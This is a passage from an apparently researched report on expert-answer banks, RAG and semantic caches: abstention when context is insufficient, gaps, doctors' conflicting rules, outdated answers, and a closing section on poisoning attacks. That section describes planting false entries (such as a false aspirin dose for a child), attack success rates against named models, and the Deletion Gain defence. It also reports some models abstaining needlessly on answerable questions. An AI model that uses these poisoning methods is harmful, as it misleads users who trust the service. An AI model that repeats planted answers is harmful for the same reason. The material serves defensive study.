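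The models answered at most 1 percent of the questions when the answer was missing, but 42 percent when one passage was misleading. Across all the prompts and checks that Setiawan tried, 60 percent of answers given with a misleading passage repeated the planted error, 36 percent were wrong in some other way, and 4 percent were right. The models had little knowledge of their own to rely on, since they could answer only 12 percent of these questions correctly without any passages.

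If the prompt includes the old question, with its words "before the operation", a near miss from the bank is an ordinary passage that lacks the answer. If the prompt contains only the old answer, the near miss looks like a direct reply to the new question, much as Setiawan's edited passages did. Including the old question requires almost nothing extra and probably prevents some bad replies.

### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

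Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage naming CERN as the laboratory is sufficient, while one explaining what causes the error is highly relevant but insufficient.

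The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the test works without knowing the right answer. But the text must contain enough information to give a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?" because Paris could be the one in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text also says that he took a train to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult examples and compared how models answered them. The figures are percentages.

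| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 5 | 13 | 23 | 62 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 | 3 | 25 | 10 | 56 | 35 |

The models usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but they abstained only a little more than half the time when it was insufficient. This overall pattern is clear, but differences between models are uncertain because only 52 examples had insufficient context.

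This work is best known for the claim that models abstain less often when given added context. Abstention fell from 100 percent of questions without retrieval to 18.6 percent with it for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. Rashtchian and Juan add that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1 percent with insufficient context.

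These comparisons are weaker than they look. Gemini's 100 percent is for FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Retrieval supplied sufficient context for 77 percent of them, so a good system should abstain much less often with retrieval. Gemma's first figure covers the whole set, while its second covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may be harder.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) made the cleaner comparison by asking the same unanswerable questions with and without retrieval. They gave 27 models a copy of the Minecraft wiki from March 2025 and asked 300 questions about features documented only later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages are near misses because they list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper.

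Retrieval raised the rate of correct abstention from 17.1 to 56.4 percent on average. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and no combination showed a significant decrease. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, invented a figure of 8 points without retrieval but abstained when given retrieved context. So the claim that context discourages abstention no longer holds as a general rule. Better models don't seem to explain why this result differs from the earlier claim, since Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and its rate of correct abstention. The more likely reason is that they counted only questions on which abstaining was right.

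Even with retrieval, the models failed to abstain correctly on 44 percent of these questions. Some denied that the item in question existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item" and would give 0 points (the right answer is 4), then offered the figure for gold. A bank could produce the same error if a patient asked about a new brand of eye drops and the generator said the brand didn't exist because no entry mentioned it.

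### What pushes the generator each way

Instructions to abstain make models answer less often from misleading passages, but also from good ones. When Setiawan told models to use only the context but didn't mention abstaining, they answered 58 percent of questions when given a misleading passage. Telling them to abstain if the context was insufficient reduced this to 42 percent, and asking them to reason about sufficiency first reduced it to 38 percent. But the plain instruction to abstain also cut the share of questions answered from good passages from 92 to 79 percent, and almost half of the lost answers were correct. According to Setiawan, models still answer from misleading passages because such instructions lead them to check whether the context contains an answer, and a misleading passage does contain one.

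Presenting retrieved text as authoritative tends to make the generator copy it or abstain needlessly. *MuninAI* (2026), a study of AI assistants for research groups, found that two Qwen models treated retrieved abstracts as authoritative. When the right document was missing, they often declined questions they could have answered from memory, and retrieval lowered their scores by 0.21 and 0.18. Many of those refusals would be acceptable to a hospital that wants only its doctors' advice, but not to a programming forum.

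Wording matters too. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, define how distracting an irrelevant passage p is for a question q as

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(the model abstains | q, p)

where the instructions tell the model to abstain if the passage lacks the answer. Among passages they had a language model write, the most distracting on average gave a wrong answer in hedged language, such as "may have been". Passages that merely discussed a related topic were the least distracting. Sharing a subject is evidently less dangerous than offering something that looks like an answer, and every entry in a bank offers an answer to something.

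The generator's own knowledge can conflict with the entry. Setiawan recounts that Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021 and found that models tended to stick to what they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that this was because the swaps were crude, and that models readily followed contradictory text when it was coherent and convincing. An expert's answer is usually both, so a generator will probably follow it in most conflicts, which is helpful if the entry fits the question and harmful if it doesn't. However, Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's answers were harder to change through context when its memory of the facts was inconsistent.

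More entries distract the generator more. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven open models the passage that held the answer together with a highly distracting one, and accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the right passage alone. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. This is close to a worst case, because they chose distracting passages already known to draw an answer from a model. They tested both orders and averaged the results, because a passage's position can affect the reply.

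Better ranking may make the remaining near misses more harmful. In Amiraz and colleagues' tests, irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked, and adding a reranker made those in the top five even more distracting. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues found that adding both a reranker and question rewriting lowered correct abstention in all 12 models they tried. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered it on average. Letting models request up to two more searches lowered the average from 56.4 to 46.4 percent and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. A bank's owner who adds such steps to find more right answers should also test them on questions the bank can't answer.

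### Faithful to the wrong entry

Many evaluators check replies for faithfulness. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes RAGAS, a common tool that measures it as

faithfulness = statements in the reply that the context supports / all statements in the reply

Suppose the generator copies the before-the-operation entry and replies to the patient, "You can wash your hair. Use your usual shampoo." The entry supports both statements, so the reply scores 2/2, or 1. If it instead replies, "The stored advice is about washing before the operation. After surgery, keep water out of your eyes. Ask the ward before you wash your hair," the entry supports only the first statement. This reply scores 1/3, lower than the one that could harm her.

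The formula leaves out the question, so the patient could have asked about driving and the first reply would still score 1.

Sachdeva and colleagues report that the Bangalore chatbot's knowledge base came to contain two doctors' rules for head baths (hair washing) after surgery, one of ten days and one of two weeks. The chatbot told some patients "10 days", others "2 weeks" and others "10-14 days". Each of the first two replies matches an entry, and the two entries together more or less support the third, so a faithfulness check would flag little.

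Joren and colleagues' sufficiency test does include the question, so it could catch the entry that applies before the operation. It would still miss the unrecorded stitch, because "Wait ten days" is a plausible answer to "When can I wash my hair?"

### How often the generator notices

A generator works from the text itself, including details that an embedding can lose, so it can detect a mismatch that cosine similarity missed. When asked about copper horse armour, Gemma 4 31B replied that the text "only lists leather, iron, gold, and diamond variants" and didn't contain the answer.

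Some of the newest models abstain nearly every time the evidence is insufficient, if the task makes abstaining easy. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images and allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer to each. In 36 runs where that was the right answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it 36 times, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 35 times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave it only 5 times. The two higher rates are far above the 50 to 62 percent in Joren and colleagues' table, but the task is so different that the improvement may not carry over to a bank of past answers.

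A high abstention rate can also come from general caution. On answerable image-recognition questions in the same test, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4 percent. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows this more directly with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. ChatGPT Astra abstained in 63 percent of responses when the right option was present, and replacing that option with a wrong one raised the rate by only 11 points. None of the eight models' rates rose by more. Among older models in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every task with contradictory evidence, but it also abstained on 26 percent of questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5.

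A model may also detect a gap and answer anyway. In a test by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient for 93 percent of 115 labelled examples. Yet when asked to answer the examples with insufficient context, it abstained on only half and gave wrong answers to 40 percent. The model didn't reliably use its ability to judge context when asked for an answer, which is a good argument for making the judgement a separate step.

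A generator that detects a mismatch can still give a partial answer. *CLADE* (2026) studies context that narrows down an answer without settling it, which suits cases like the two rules for head baths. If a patient asks on the third day, it is too early whether the limit is ten days or two weeks. The generator can tell her it is too early and leave the exact date to her doctor.

The generator is least likely to notice a missing fact when that fact is about the patient. It would have to recognise that the answer depends on something she hasn't mentioned, such as a stitch, and ask about it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that left out necessary information, and sometimes gave a definite answer even after recognising the omission.

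## What the bank contains: gaps, disagreements and outdated answers

Even a generator that noticed every mismatch could take a right answer from the bank only if an expert had put one there.

### Estimating what the bank will miss

Questions usually have a long tail, meaning that a few come up constantly and a great many come up once or twice. Nearly every cataract patient wants to know when they can wash their hair, but few ask when they can play the trumpet. Each rare question is unlikely, but there are so many that some arrive every week. Gaps cause wrong answers as well as refusals, which is probably partly why preloading the cache reduced false hits in the banking experiments.

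A log of past questions is enough to estimate how often the next one will be new. First, someone sorts the N logged questions into types, so that two questions belong to the same type if one answer would serve both. If N₁ types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next question belongs to a type missing from the log is about

N₁ / N

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, predicts the share of future questions that will be of types not yet logged. It divides the number of types that occurred once by the total number of questions logged. If a hospital has logged 10,000 questions and 1,200 types occurred once, the estimate is 1,200 / 10,000, so about 12 percent of future questions will fall outside a bank that answers everything in the log. This works because any logged question could have been the last to arrive,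 and it would then have been new only if nobody else in the log had asked it, which is true of 12 percent of the logged questions.

By the same reasoning, question types that have occurred once so far will make up about 2N₂ / N of future questions, where N₂ is the number of types that have occurred twice. If N₂ is 400, that is 8 percent. A bank limited to types that have occurred at least twice would miss about 20 percent of new questions. To reduce that to 12 percent, experts would have to write answers for the 1,200 types that have occurred once.

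The estimate depends on how the questions are sorted into types. Someone who treats all questions about washing hair as one type, whether or not the patient had a stitch, will count too few rare types and overestimate coverage. The estimate is also reliable only if future questions resemble past ones. When the hospital switches to a new brand of eye drops, patients start asking about a product that isn't in the log, but the estimate that day is still 12 percent. A tax office's estimate can become outdated in the same way when a new law takes effect. Using only last month's questions would reveal the change sooner but make the estimate noisier.

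A high share of repeated questions doesn't guarantee high coverage either. In *AgriBot*, Jain, Sahit and colleagues (2025) analysed records from India's Kisan Call Centres and found that 92 percent of calls from Maharashtra in 2017 were redundant. But about 64 percent of all the queries in their data concerned the weather, and stored answers to those soon go out of date. Jain and colleagues used a live weather service for them instead.

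A bank also has gaps that general entries cannot fill. The Bangalore chatbot replied "I don't know" to 9 percent of medical questions and 23 percent of logistical ones. Sachdeva and colleagues traced about 38 percent of these replies to missing material, such as which light yoga postures are safe after surgery. Another 29 percent came from questions about one patient's case, such as the blood sugar level she should maintain before her operation.

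### How doctors' corrections enter the bank

The 24-week Bangalore trial, with 318 patients and attendants, shows in detail how an expert bank grows. When the operating doctor marks a reply as inaccurate or incomplete and types a correction, the system merges the correction with the reply and sends the result to the patient. A senior surgeon chooses which question-answer pairs enter the bank and may edit the answers first.

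The surgeon reviewed 290 pairs and approved 205 (70.69 percent). About half of the approved pairs entered the bank unchanged. Most edits added information, and the stored answers were on average 84 percent longer than the first expert's versions. Sachdeva and colleagues also report factual corrections to 7.62 percent of answers. Judging from their other counts, this appears to be a share of the roughly 105 edited answers, not of all those reviewed, which makes about eight corrections.

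Most of those corrections reflected differences in preference rather than plain mistakes. For example, when an attendant asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor advised waiting a month, and the surgeon changed this to about three weeks for the bank.

A few edits removed details, and this can cause harm that is hard to detect later. One doctor had written that the patient could read "if comfortable with existing glasses", or could ask about temporary reading glasses at the next check-up. The surgeon shortened this to say that patients can resume reading. The new version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the condition, which neither a reranker nor a generator can recover from the entry.

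Experts marked 65.6 percent of the chatbot's replies accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6 percent in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the improvement to the growing bank, which is plausible. But the trial had no comparison group, so the improvement may also have come from patients asking easier questions later on, or from experts becoming more willing to approve replies after months of checking them.

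Experts also left the answers to 25 percent of logistical questions unverified, compared with 1 percent for medical questions. Many of the unverified questions came in a rush on the day before surgery. Many also concerned a single patient's schedule, and correcting those answers couldn't add anything to the bank, so it saved the expert no work later.

### When two doctors disagree

The bank's conflicting advice on washing hair arose from this process. The chatbot told a patient that she could take a head bath ten days after surgery, and an operating doctor verified the reply. Another doctor rejected the same advice and wrote, "Ideally wait for 2 weeks." The surgeon added this correction to the bank, but the ten-day rule remained in use. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested language models on questions from what appears to be the same chatbot. It includes a doctor-approved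 reply about shaving that also tells the patient to avoid a head bath or shampoo for 15 days.

These doctors are not necessarily wrong, since a longer wait may just be more cautious. But the search compares questions, so a disagreement between answers has no effect on the ranking. Suppose the bank stores the ten-day rule under "When can I take a head bath?" and the two-week rule under "When can I wash my hair?" If the system uses only the top entry, a patient who writes "head bath" will get the ten-day rule and one who writes "wash my hair" will get the two-week rule. If it retrieves three entries, as the Bangalore chatbot does, the generator will probably receive both rules and have to choose one or blend them.

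Instructing the generator to prefer the newest material, as the chatbot's prompt does, is a poor way to settle disagreements between doctors, because the last doctor to make a correction sets the rule for every other doctor's patients until another doctor changes it back. In the trial, doctors kept correcting the replies to suit their own preferences.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the bank, or storing standard answers with blanks for each doctor to fill in. Either could work because the system already sends each patient's questions to the doctor operating on her. Splitting the bank would leave fewer entries for each doctor's patients, so answers with blanks seem better where doctors' rules differ, with shared entries for everything else.

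They also want the person who approves an entry to see the bank's existing entries on the subject. Similarity search is well suited to this because it only has to find the related entries, and the surgeon can then judge whether the answers conflict.

### A bank built from farmers' calls

The Kisan Call Centre logs are too large for an expert to review. The centres recorded more than 6.1 million live calls in 2016–17 alone, according to *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers* (Gandhi and Johnson, 2017), a study for the Indian government. KisanQRS, which Rehman and colleagues built from these logs, relies instead on how often advisers gave the same answer.

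The program first removes questions about weather and market prices. It then deletes the crop's name from each remaining question, so that "yellowing on melon" and "sugarcane yellowing" both become "yellowing". Next it groups the questions using

similarity = 0.8 × cosine similarity + 0.2 × word overlap

where word overlap is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words in both. A neural network learns to assign each new question to one of these groups. The program keeps the group's answers for the farmer's crop and sorts them into clusters of similar answers. It ranks the clusters by size and returns one answer from each, choosing the one that covers the most keywords.

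Rehman and colleagues report that, with the strictest grouping they tested, the network assigned questions to the right group with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93.9 to 96.6 percent in five states. The ranking of answers scored 96.2 percent, where 100 means the ideal order. Neither figure measures whether the advice would work. The "right" group is the one the program's own clustering produced, and the ranking score compares the order of the returned answers with the best order of those same answers, so five bad answers in a sensible order could score well.

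For a further score, they treat every answer in the right group as relevant. One of their examples shows how much this assumes. For "What is the fertilizer dose for mosambi?", a question about a citrus fruit, the program returns five stored answers. One recommends 400 grams of a mixed fertiliser per plant, with neem cake and 20 kilograms of cow dung. Another recommends 100 grams of urea per tree, with smaller or larger amounts of two other products. A third recommends a spray. A fourth, read literally, recommends 120 kilograms of nitrogen per plant, which must be a recording error.

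Some of these doses may suit young trees and others mature ones, but all five stored questions read "Fertilizer dose for Mosambi", so nobody can tell which farmer needed which dose. Jain and colleagues found that answers to the same question differed between states, within districts and between seasons. Ranking by cluster size gives the new farmer the answer that suited the most earlier callers, or the one advisers were most used to giving.

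Some records also pair a question with an unrelated answer. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a question about fertiliser for grapes matched the stored question "fertilizer for grape", whose answer was a spray against blight on tomatoes. Their main accuracy figure, 86 percent, measures how well the new question matches the stored one, so this reply could count as a success.

Gandhi and Johnson asked 458 farmers who used the service whether the adviser's answer was useful and solved their problem. About 57 percent agreed, 36 percent partly agreed and 7 percent disagreed. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) cites the 57 percent and concludes that the other 43 percent still had their problem, but most of those farmers had partly agreed.

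The survey figure covers every kind of call, so it isn't a direct measure of the stored answers. IIM Ahmedabad's *Agro-Economic Policy Briefs* (2017) report that 67 percent of farmers were satisfied with technical information, compared with 28 percent for information on government schemes. The answers in a bank of technical advice might therefore have satisfied a larger share of farmers than the survey figure indicates. But these farmers spoke to an adviser who could ask about their fields, so the same answers would probably help fewer of the farmers who later received them from a bank.

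### Recovering the missing context

Vijayvargia and colleagues' chatbot, Krishi Sathi, asks for missing details before it searches. For a question about irrigating grapes, it asks for the state, the season, the variety and any soil test results. This works only if the stored material records the same details. For example, knowing that a farmer's mosambi trees are three years old helps little, because none of the five doses for mosambi is listed with a tree age.

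The Bangalore hospital had much of this context in its files, but Ramjee and colleagues chose not to connect the chatbot to patient records. They were concerned that language models can memorise personal information in their training data and later reveal it. Putting a record in a prompt doesn't by itself train the model, so the hospital could avoid that risk, but it would still be sending private data to an outside service. A more modest approach would be to store only the conditions that affect the advice, such as "had a stitch" and "three days after surgery", without the patient's name.

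### When a right answer becomes wrong

A stored answer can become wrong even though the question hasn't changed. One of Jain and colleagues' examples is a stored wheat price of 1,800 to 2,200 rupees. If a farmer asks for the price in the same words a year later, the question will match that entry with a similarity of 1, so neither a similarity threshold nor a better embedding model will exclude it.

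*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of outdated material using facts that changed in Wikipedia articles during 2024. The collection held both old and new versions of the articles. An ordinary keyword search returned a current document among its top five results for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent.

They then gave language models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages on similar subjects, and tested the effect of adding one outdated passage. The models also received today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

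| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage added, most relevant first | Outdated passage added, newest first | Outdated passage added, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 61.7 |

A single outdated passage harmed answers far more than irrelevant passages did, even when the dates were shown. Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model but hurt the smallest, so a bank's owner would need to test the order with the generator they use. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may handle dates better. The old and new passages were also nearly identical, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, which makes them harder to tell apart than most old and new web pages. A bank that keeps both an old answer and its revision would have much the same problem.

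Ranking answers by how often experts gave them, as KisanQRS does, makes the problem of outdated answers worse. A new recommendation starts as a cluster of one answer, so it ranks below old advice that experts repeated for years.

Outdated answers often remain unchanged even after users point them out. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) examined answers that users had identified as obsolete. At most 27.4 percent of them were later updated. Users added new answers in 33.3 percent of cases, some of which also received an update, and at least half of the obsolete answers got neither. When users add a new answer without updating the old one, a retrieval system can return either. More than half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted, so a recent date doesn't prove that an answer is current.

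### Dates, expiry and review

The simplest defence against outdated answers is to lower the scores of older entries. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88 to 50 percent. The share with a current document also fell, from 87 to 70 percent, because old material is often still right.

Suppose a system multiplies each similarity by e^(−a²/2), where a is the entry's age in years. A valid entry on washing hair after the operation, with a similarity of 0.91, drops to 0.55 after one year and 0.12 after two. A new entry on washing hair *before* the operation keeps its score of 0.86 and ranks first, although the older advice may stay valid for a decade.

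Expiry dates suited to each kind of answer can keep the system from returning outdated ones. A wheat price might expire after a day, and advice on a government scheme might expire when applications close. The system can then withhold the expired entry and send it to an expert, who may only need to confirm it. Deleting it automatically would leave a gap in the bank.

Aftercare advice has no expiry date, but it is often based on a leaflet or guideline. If each entry records its source and the version used, the system can flag every dependent entry when a new version appears. This isn't possible for much of the Kisan Call Centre log. Of the 140 advisers whom Gandhi and Johnson surveyed, 91 percent said they frequently answered from their own knowledge, and only 28 percent said that government materials were frequently updated. IIM Ahmedabad recommended creating a special unit to build and maintain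 a proper database.

An expert needs to reread entries that have no source. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 entries takes 50 hours, so it makes sense to start with those that patients use most and those that could do the most harm. Neither the Bangalore trial nor the Kisan Call Centre study compared review schedules, so the owner has to judge how often to review entries.

A reviewer who changes one entry must also find the same advice elsewhere in the bank. If the Bangalore hospital had stored the approved reply about shaving, that reply would still have contained the 15-day rule after the hair-washing entry was corrected. A search of the stored questions could easily miss the reply because its question is about shaving, so the reviewer should search the stored answers too.

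## Entries planted to mislead

Someone who can add text to a bank can plant a false answer under a question similar to one that other people will ask. When someone asks that question, the search ranks the planted entry highly, just as it would a good one. Security researchers call this poisoning. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child may take aspirin and receives a planted answer that a low dose is safe. Other attackers might want to advertise a product or send people to a fraudulent website.

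### Who can write to the bank

The risk depends first on who can add entries.

| Who can add an entry | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Experts only | An expert's account, or a dishonest expert |
| Users, after an expert approves | A false entry that the reviewer accepts |
| Every user, automatically | Ordinary access to the service |

Giving only experts access keeps out most attackers, but not all. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, point out that an insider can add false text to a company's private collection. Public sources are more exposed. The paper cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. If a bank's owner keeps entries and web pages in one index, strict control of the entries does not protect the pages.

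When users submit entries for approval, safety depends on how carefully the reviewer checks them. A planted answer can be as well written as a real one, so the reviewer has to check its facts. The reviewer also has to check that the answer matches the question, since a true answer stored under the wrong question can mislead. The Bangalore hospital's system is safer than most such systems because patients supply only the questions.

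In a shared semantic cache, any question without a match creates a new entry, so anyone who can ask a question can add one. Wu and colleagues attacked the caches that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer to cloud customers, using the default settings and without knowing which embedding models the caches used. The attacks succeeded 82, 89 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. They blame a lack of access control. Giving each user a separate cache would stop an attacker's entries from reaching other users, but it would save little money because one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

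Planted entries tend to disappear from caches, but a bank may keep them for years. Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default. The open-source GPTCache keeps only 1,000 entries by default.

A bank's owner can also unintentionally let every user add entries. If a user can steer a reply that ComRAG saves, and its scorer rates that reply highly, the user has in effect written an entry.

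### A cache returns it, a generator reads it

A semantic cache returns a planted answer directly to the user. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that this weakness is inherent in the design. A cryptographic hash function gives unrelated outputs for two texts that differ by one letter, which makes it very hard to find a second text that matches the first. A semantic cache must give similar texts similar embeddings to recognize paraphrases, which makes a matching text easier to construct. The paper's attack replaced the proper response with a planted one 86 percent of the time.

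In a RAG system, the generator can still reject a false entry after it is retrieved, but it almost never did in tests by Zou and colleagues. They added five false texts for each of 100 questions to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The generator, Google's PaLM 2, then gave the planted answer to 91 to 99 percent of the questions, depending on the collection. Nearly all of the five texts retrieved for each question were planted, so the generator had little other text to draw on.

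In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) made the test harder for the attacker, using newer models and only one planted text. They kept only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the planted answer, as a range across three question sets.

| Generator | Plain false claim | Most effective of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
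| Mistral 7B | 61–73 | 86–94 |
| GPT-4o | 25–44 | 41–67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66 | 91–99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46 | 69–91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49 | 48–60 |

Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-5.2 repeated planted answers more often than the older GPT-4o. Of the 15 attack scenarios in *Semantic Chameleon*, a 2026 study, seven succeeded against GPT-5.3, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4.

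The lowest rate comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which planted text in product documents. Its attacks succeeded on average 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8 percent of the time against GPT-4o. Four kinds of attack, including attempts to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5 percent of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often. Planted false facts succeeded every time against GPT-4o. A false answer in a bank is the same kind of attack, and it contains no suspicious instruction that a model could detect.

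Some of these rates are probably too high, because many researchers count any reply that contains the planted answer, even if the reply rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference with Llama 3 8B and one planted passage. The planted answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear. The same answer had appeared in 17 replies before they planted the passage.

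Other texts in the collection can protect the generator from planted ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62 percent of the time. When they added more texts containing the right answer, success fell to 11 percent and then to 3 percent, partly because the search returned fewer of the planted texts. The attack that held up best still succeeded 20 percent of the time in the largest collection. Many banks hold only one entry on a given point, so there may be no other entry to counter a planted one.

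Defences applied after retrieval gave uneven results. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, asking the generator to compare the retrieved texts with its own knowledge reduced GPT-5.2's rate for the plain false claim from 40–66 percent to 9 percent. This method should help much less with a hospital's telephone number or a surgeon's own rule about washing hair, which the model cannot check against its own knowledge. In Dahal and Xiong's test, a simple warning about unreliable evidence raised endorsement from 35 to 61 percent.

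They also tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage, the best detectors stopped 59 of the 60 replies containing the false answer. With five, they stopped none of 96 such replies, presumably because a planted passage no longer stood out from the rest.

### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on validity appeared earlier, designed a defence for semantic caches against attackers who can only ask questions. It relies on the cache's language model writing the stored answers, and they assume that the model answers any plain wording of a question correctly. To get a false answer stored, an attacker must therefore add something to the question that changes the answer but barely moves the embedding.

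Deleting the addition should make the stored question *more* similar to an ordinary user's question. Deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually makes it less similar. For a stored question k and a new question q, the defence computes

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where E gives the embedding of a text and the maximum is over shortened versions s of the stored question. This quantity is called Deletion Gain. To make the shortened versions, the cache cuts the question into four equal parts and, separately, into two-word pieces. It then keeps every run of consecutive pieces except the whole question. It embeds these versions when it stores the entry, so checking a match later takes only a few quick calculations.

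If the gain exceeds a set threshold, the Answer Check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer y. Let s* be the shortened version with the largest gain. The check uses two measures:

- Answer deletion loss is cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s*), E(y)), the amount by which the deletion makes the question less similar to its stored answer.
- Echo is the number of deleted words that appear in the stored answer but not in the new question, leaving out common words such as "the".

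The Answer Check triggers if the loss exceeds its own threshold or if Echo is at least 1. The cache rejects the match only when both Deletion Gain and the Answer Check trigger, in which case the language model writes a new answer.

Three examples from the paper show the possible outcomes. In each, the new question asks the same thing in different words.

| Stored question | Text deleted | Similarity before and after | Answer Check | Decision |
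|---|---|---|---|---|
| What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945? | 1945 | 0.974, 0.996 | Triggers, because the answer repeats "1945" | Reject |
| what was john adams wifes' name? | what was | 0.996, 0.995 | Not needed | Reuse |
| Please tell me. what is the longest english word in the dictionary | Please tell me | 0.939, 0.986 | Doesn't trigger | Reuse |

The last example shows why Deletion Gain isn't enough by itself, since deleting polite phrases and harmless instructions also produces a gain. When stored questions contained such phrases, Deletion Gain alone wrongly rejected 48 to 94 percent of valid matches, and adding the Answer Check reduced this to 6 to 13 percent. Deletion Gain is still needed because the Answer Check alone blocked 66 percent of the hardest class of planted entries, compared with 82 percent for the two together.

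### When the gain stays positive

The cache doesn't know where the attacker's addition begins, so its shortened versions may not include the question exactly as it would read without the addition. Call that clean question r. Its advantage over the full stored question is

γ = cos(E(r), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Suppose that, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, some shortened version s lies within a distance ε of r. The cosine with q is then a dot product with a vector of length 1, so moving from r to s can lower it by at most ε. Hence cos(E(s), E(q)) ≥ cos(E(r), E(q)) − ε. Subtracting cos(E(k), E(q)) from both sides gives

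DG(k, q) ≥ γ − ε

The gain is therefore positive whenever ε is smaller than γ.

In practice, this guarantee is weaker than the test results. For 267 planted entries whose clean question was known, the median γ was 0.019. The median cosine between the clean question and the shortened version that the defence selected was 0.994, a distance of about 0.11. The guarantee does not apply at that distance, though the cache may have held a closer version. Deletion Gain still exceeded its threshold for 97 percent of these entries. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between s and r points away from the new question. That case was rare.

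### How well the defence worked

Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 planted entries, split almost equally among three classes of attack. They again allowed about 5 percent of valid matches to be wrongly rejected. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote the stored answers, and another model judged whether each answer was the false one. All figures are percentages of the planted entries.

| Planted questions | Blocked | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, higher similarity threshold | Attack success, both checks |
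|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, of ordinary length | 82.0 | 30.0 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| With a more visible addition | 95.6 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 2.6 |
| With computer-optimised text | 98.2 | 91.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

In the class hardest to detect, the defence missed 18 percent of the entries, but only 0.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. Most of the missed entries were harmless because their additions had failed to produce a false answer. Blending the addition into the question makes the attack harder to detect but also less likely to work.

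The defence still blocked most attacks when attackers knew about it. Attackers who could see their Deletion Gain scores and revise their entries succeeded against 2.5 percent of targets, compared with 26.2 percent without the defence. Those who also knew the exact wording of the future question succeeded against 8.7 percent, compared with 58.7 percent without the defence. With three other embedding models, the defence blocked 71 to 80 percent of the hardest class. A language model asked to judge each match blocked 72 percent but took 4.4 seconds per match, whereas Deletion Gain and the Answer Check took about 0.02 milliseconds.

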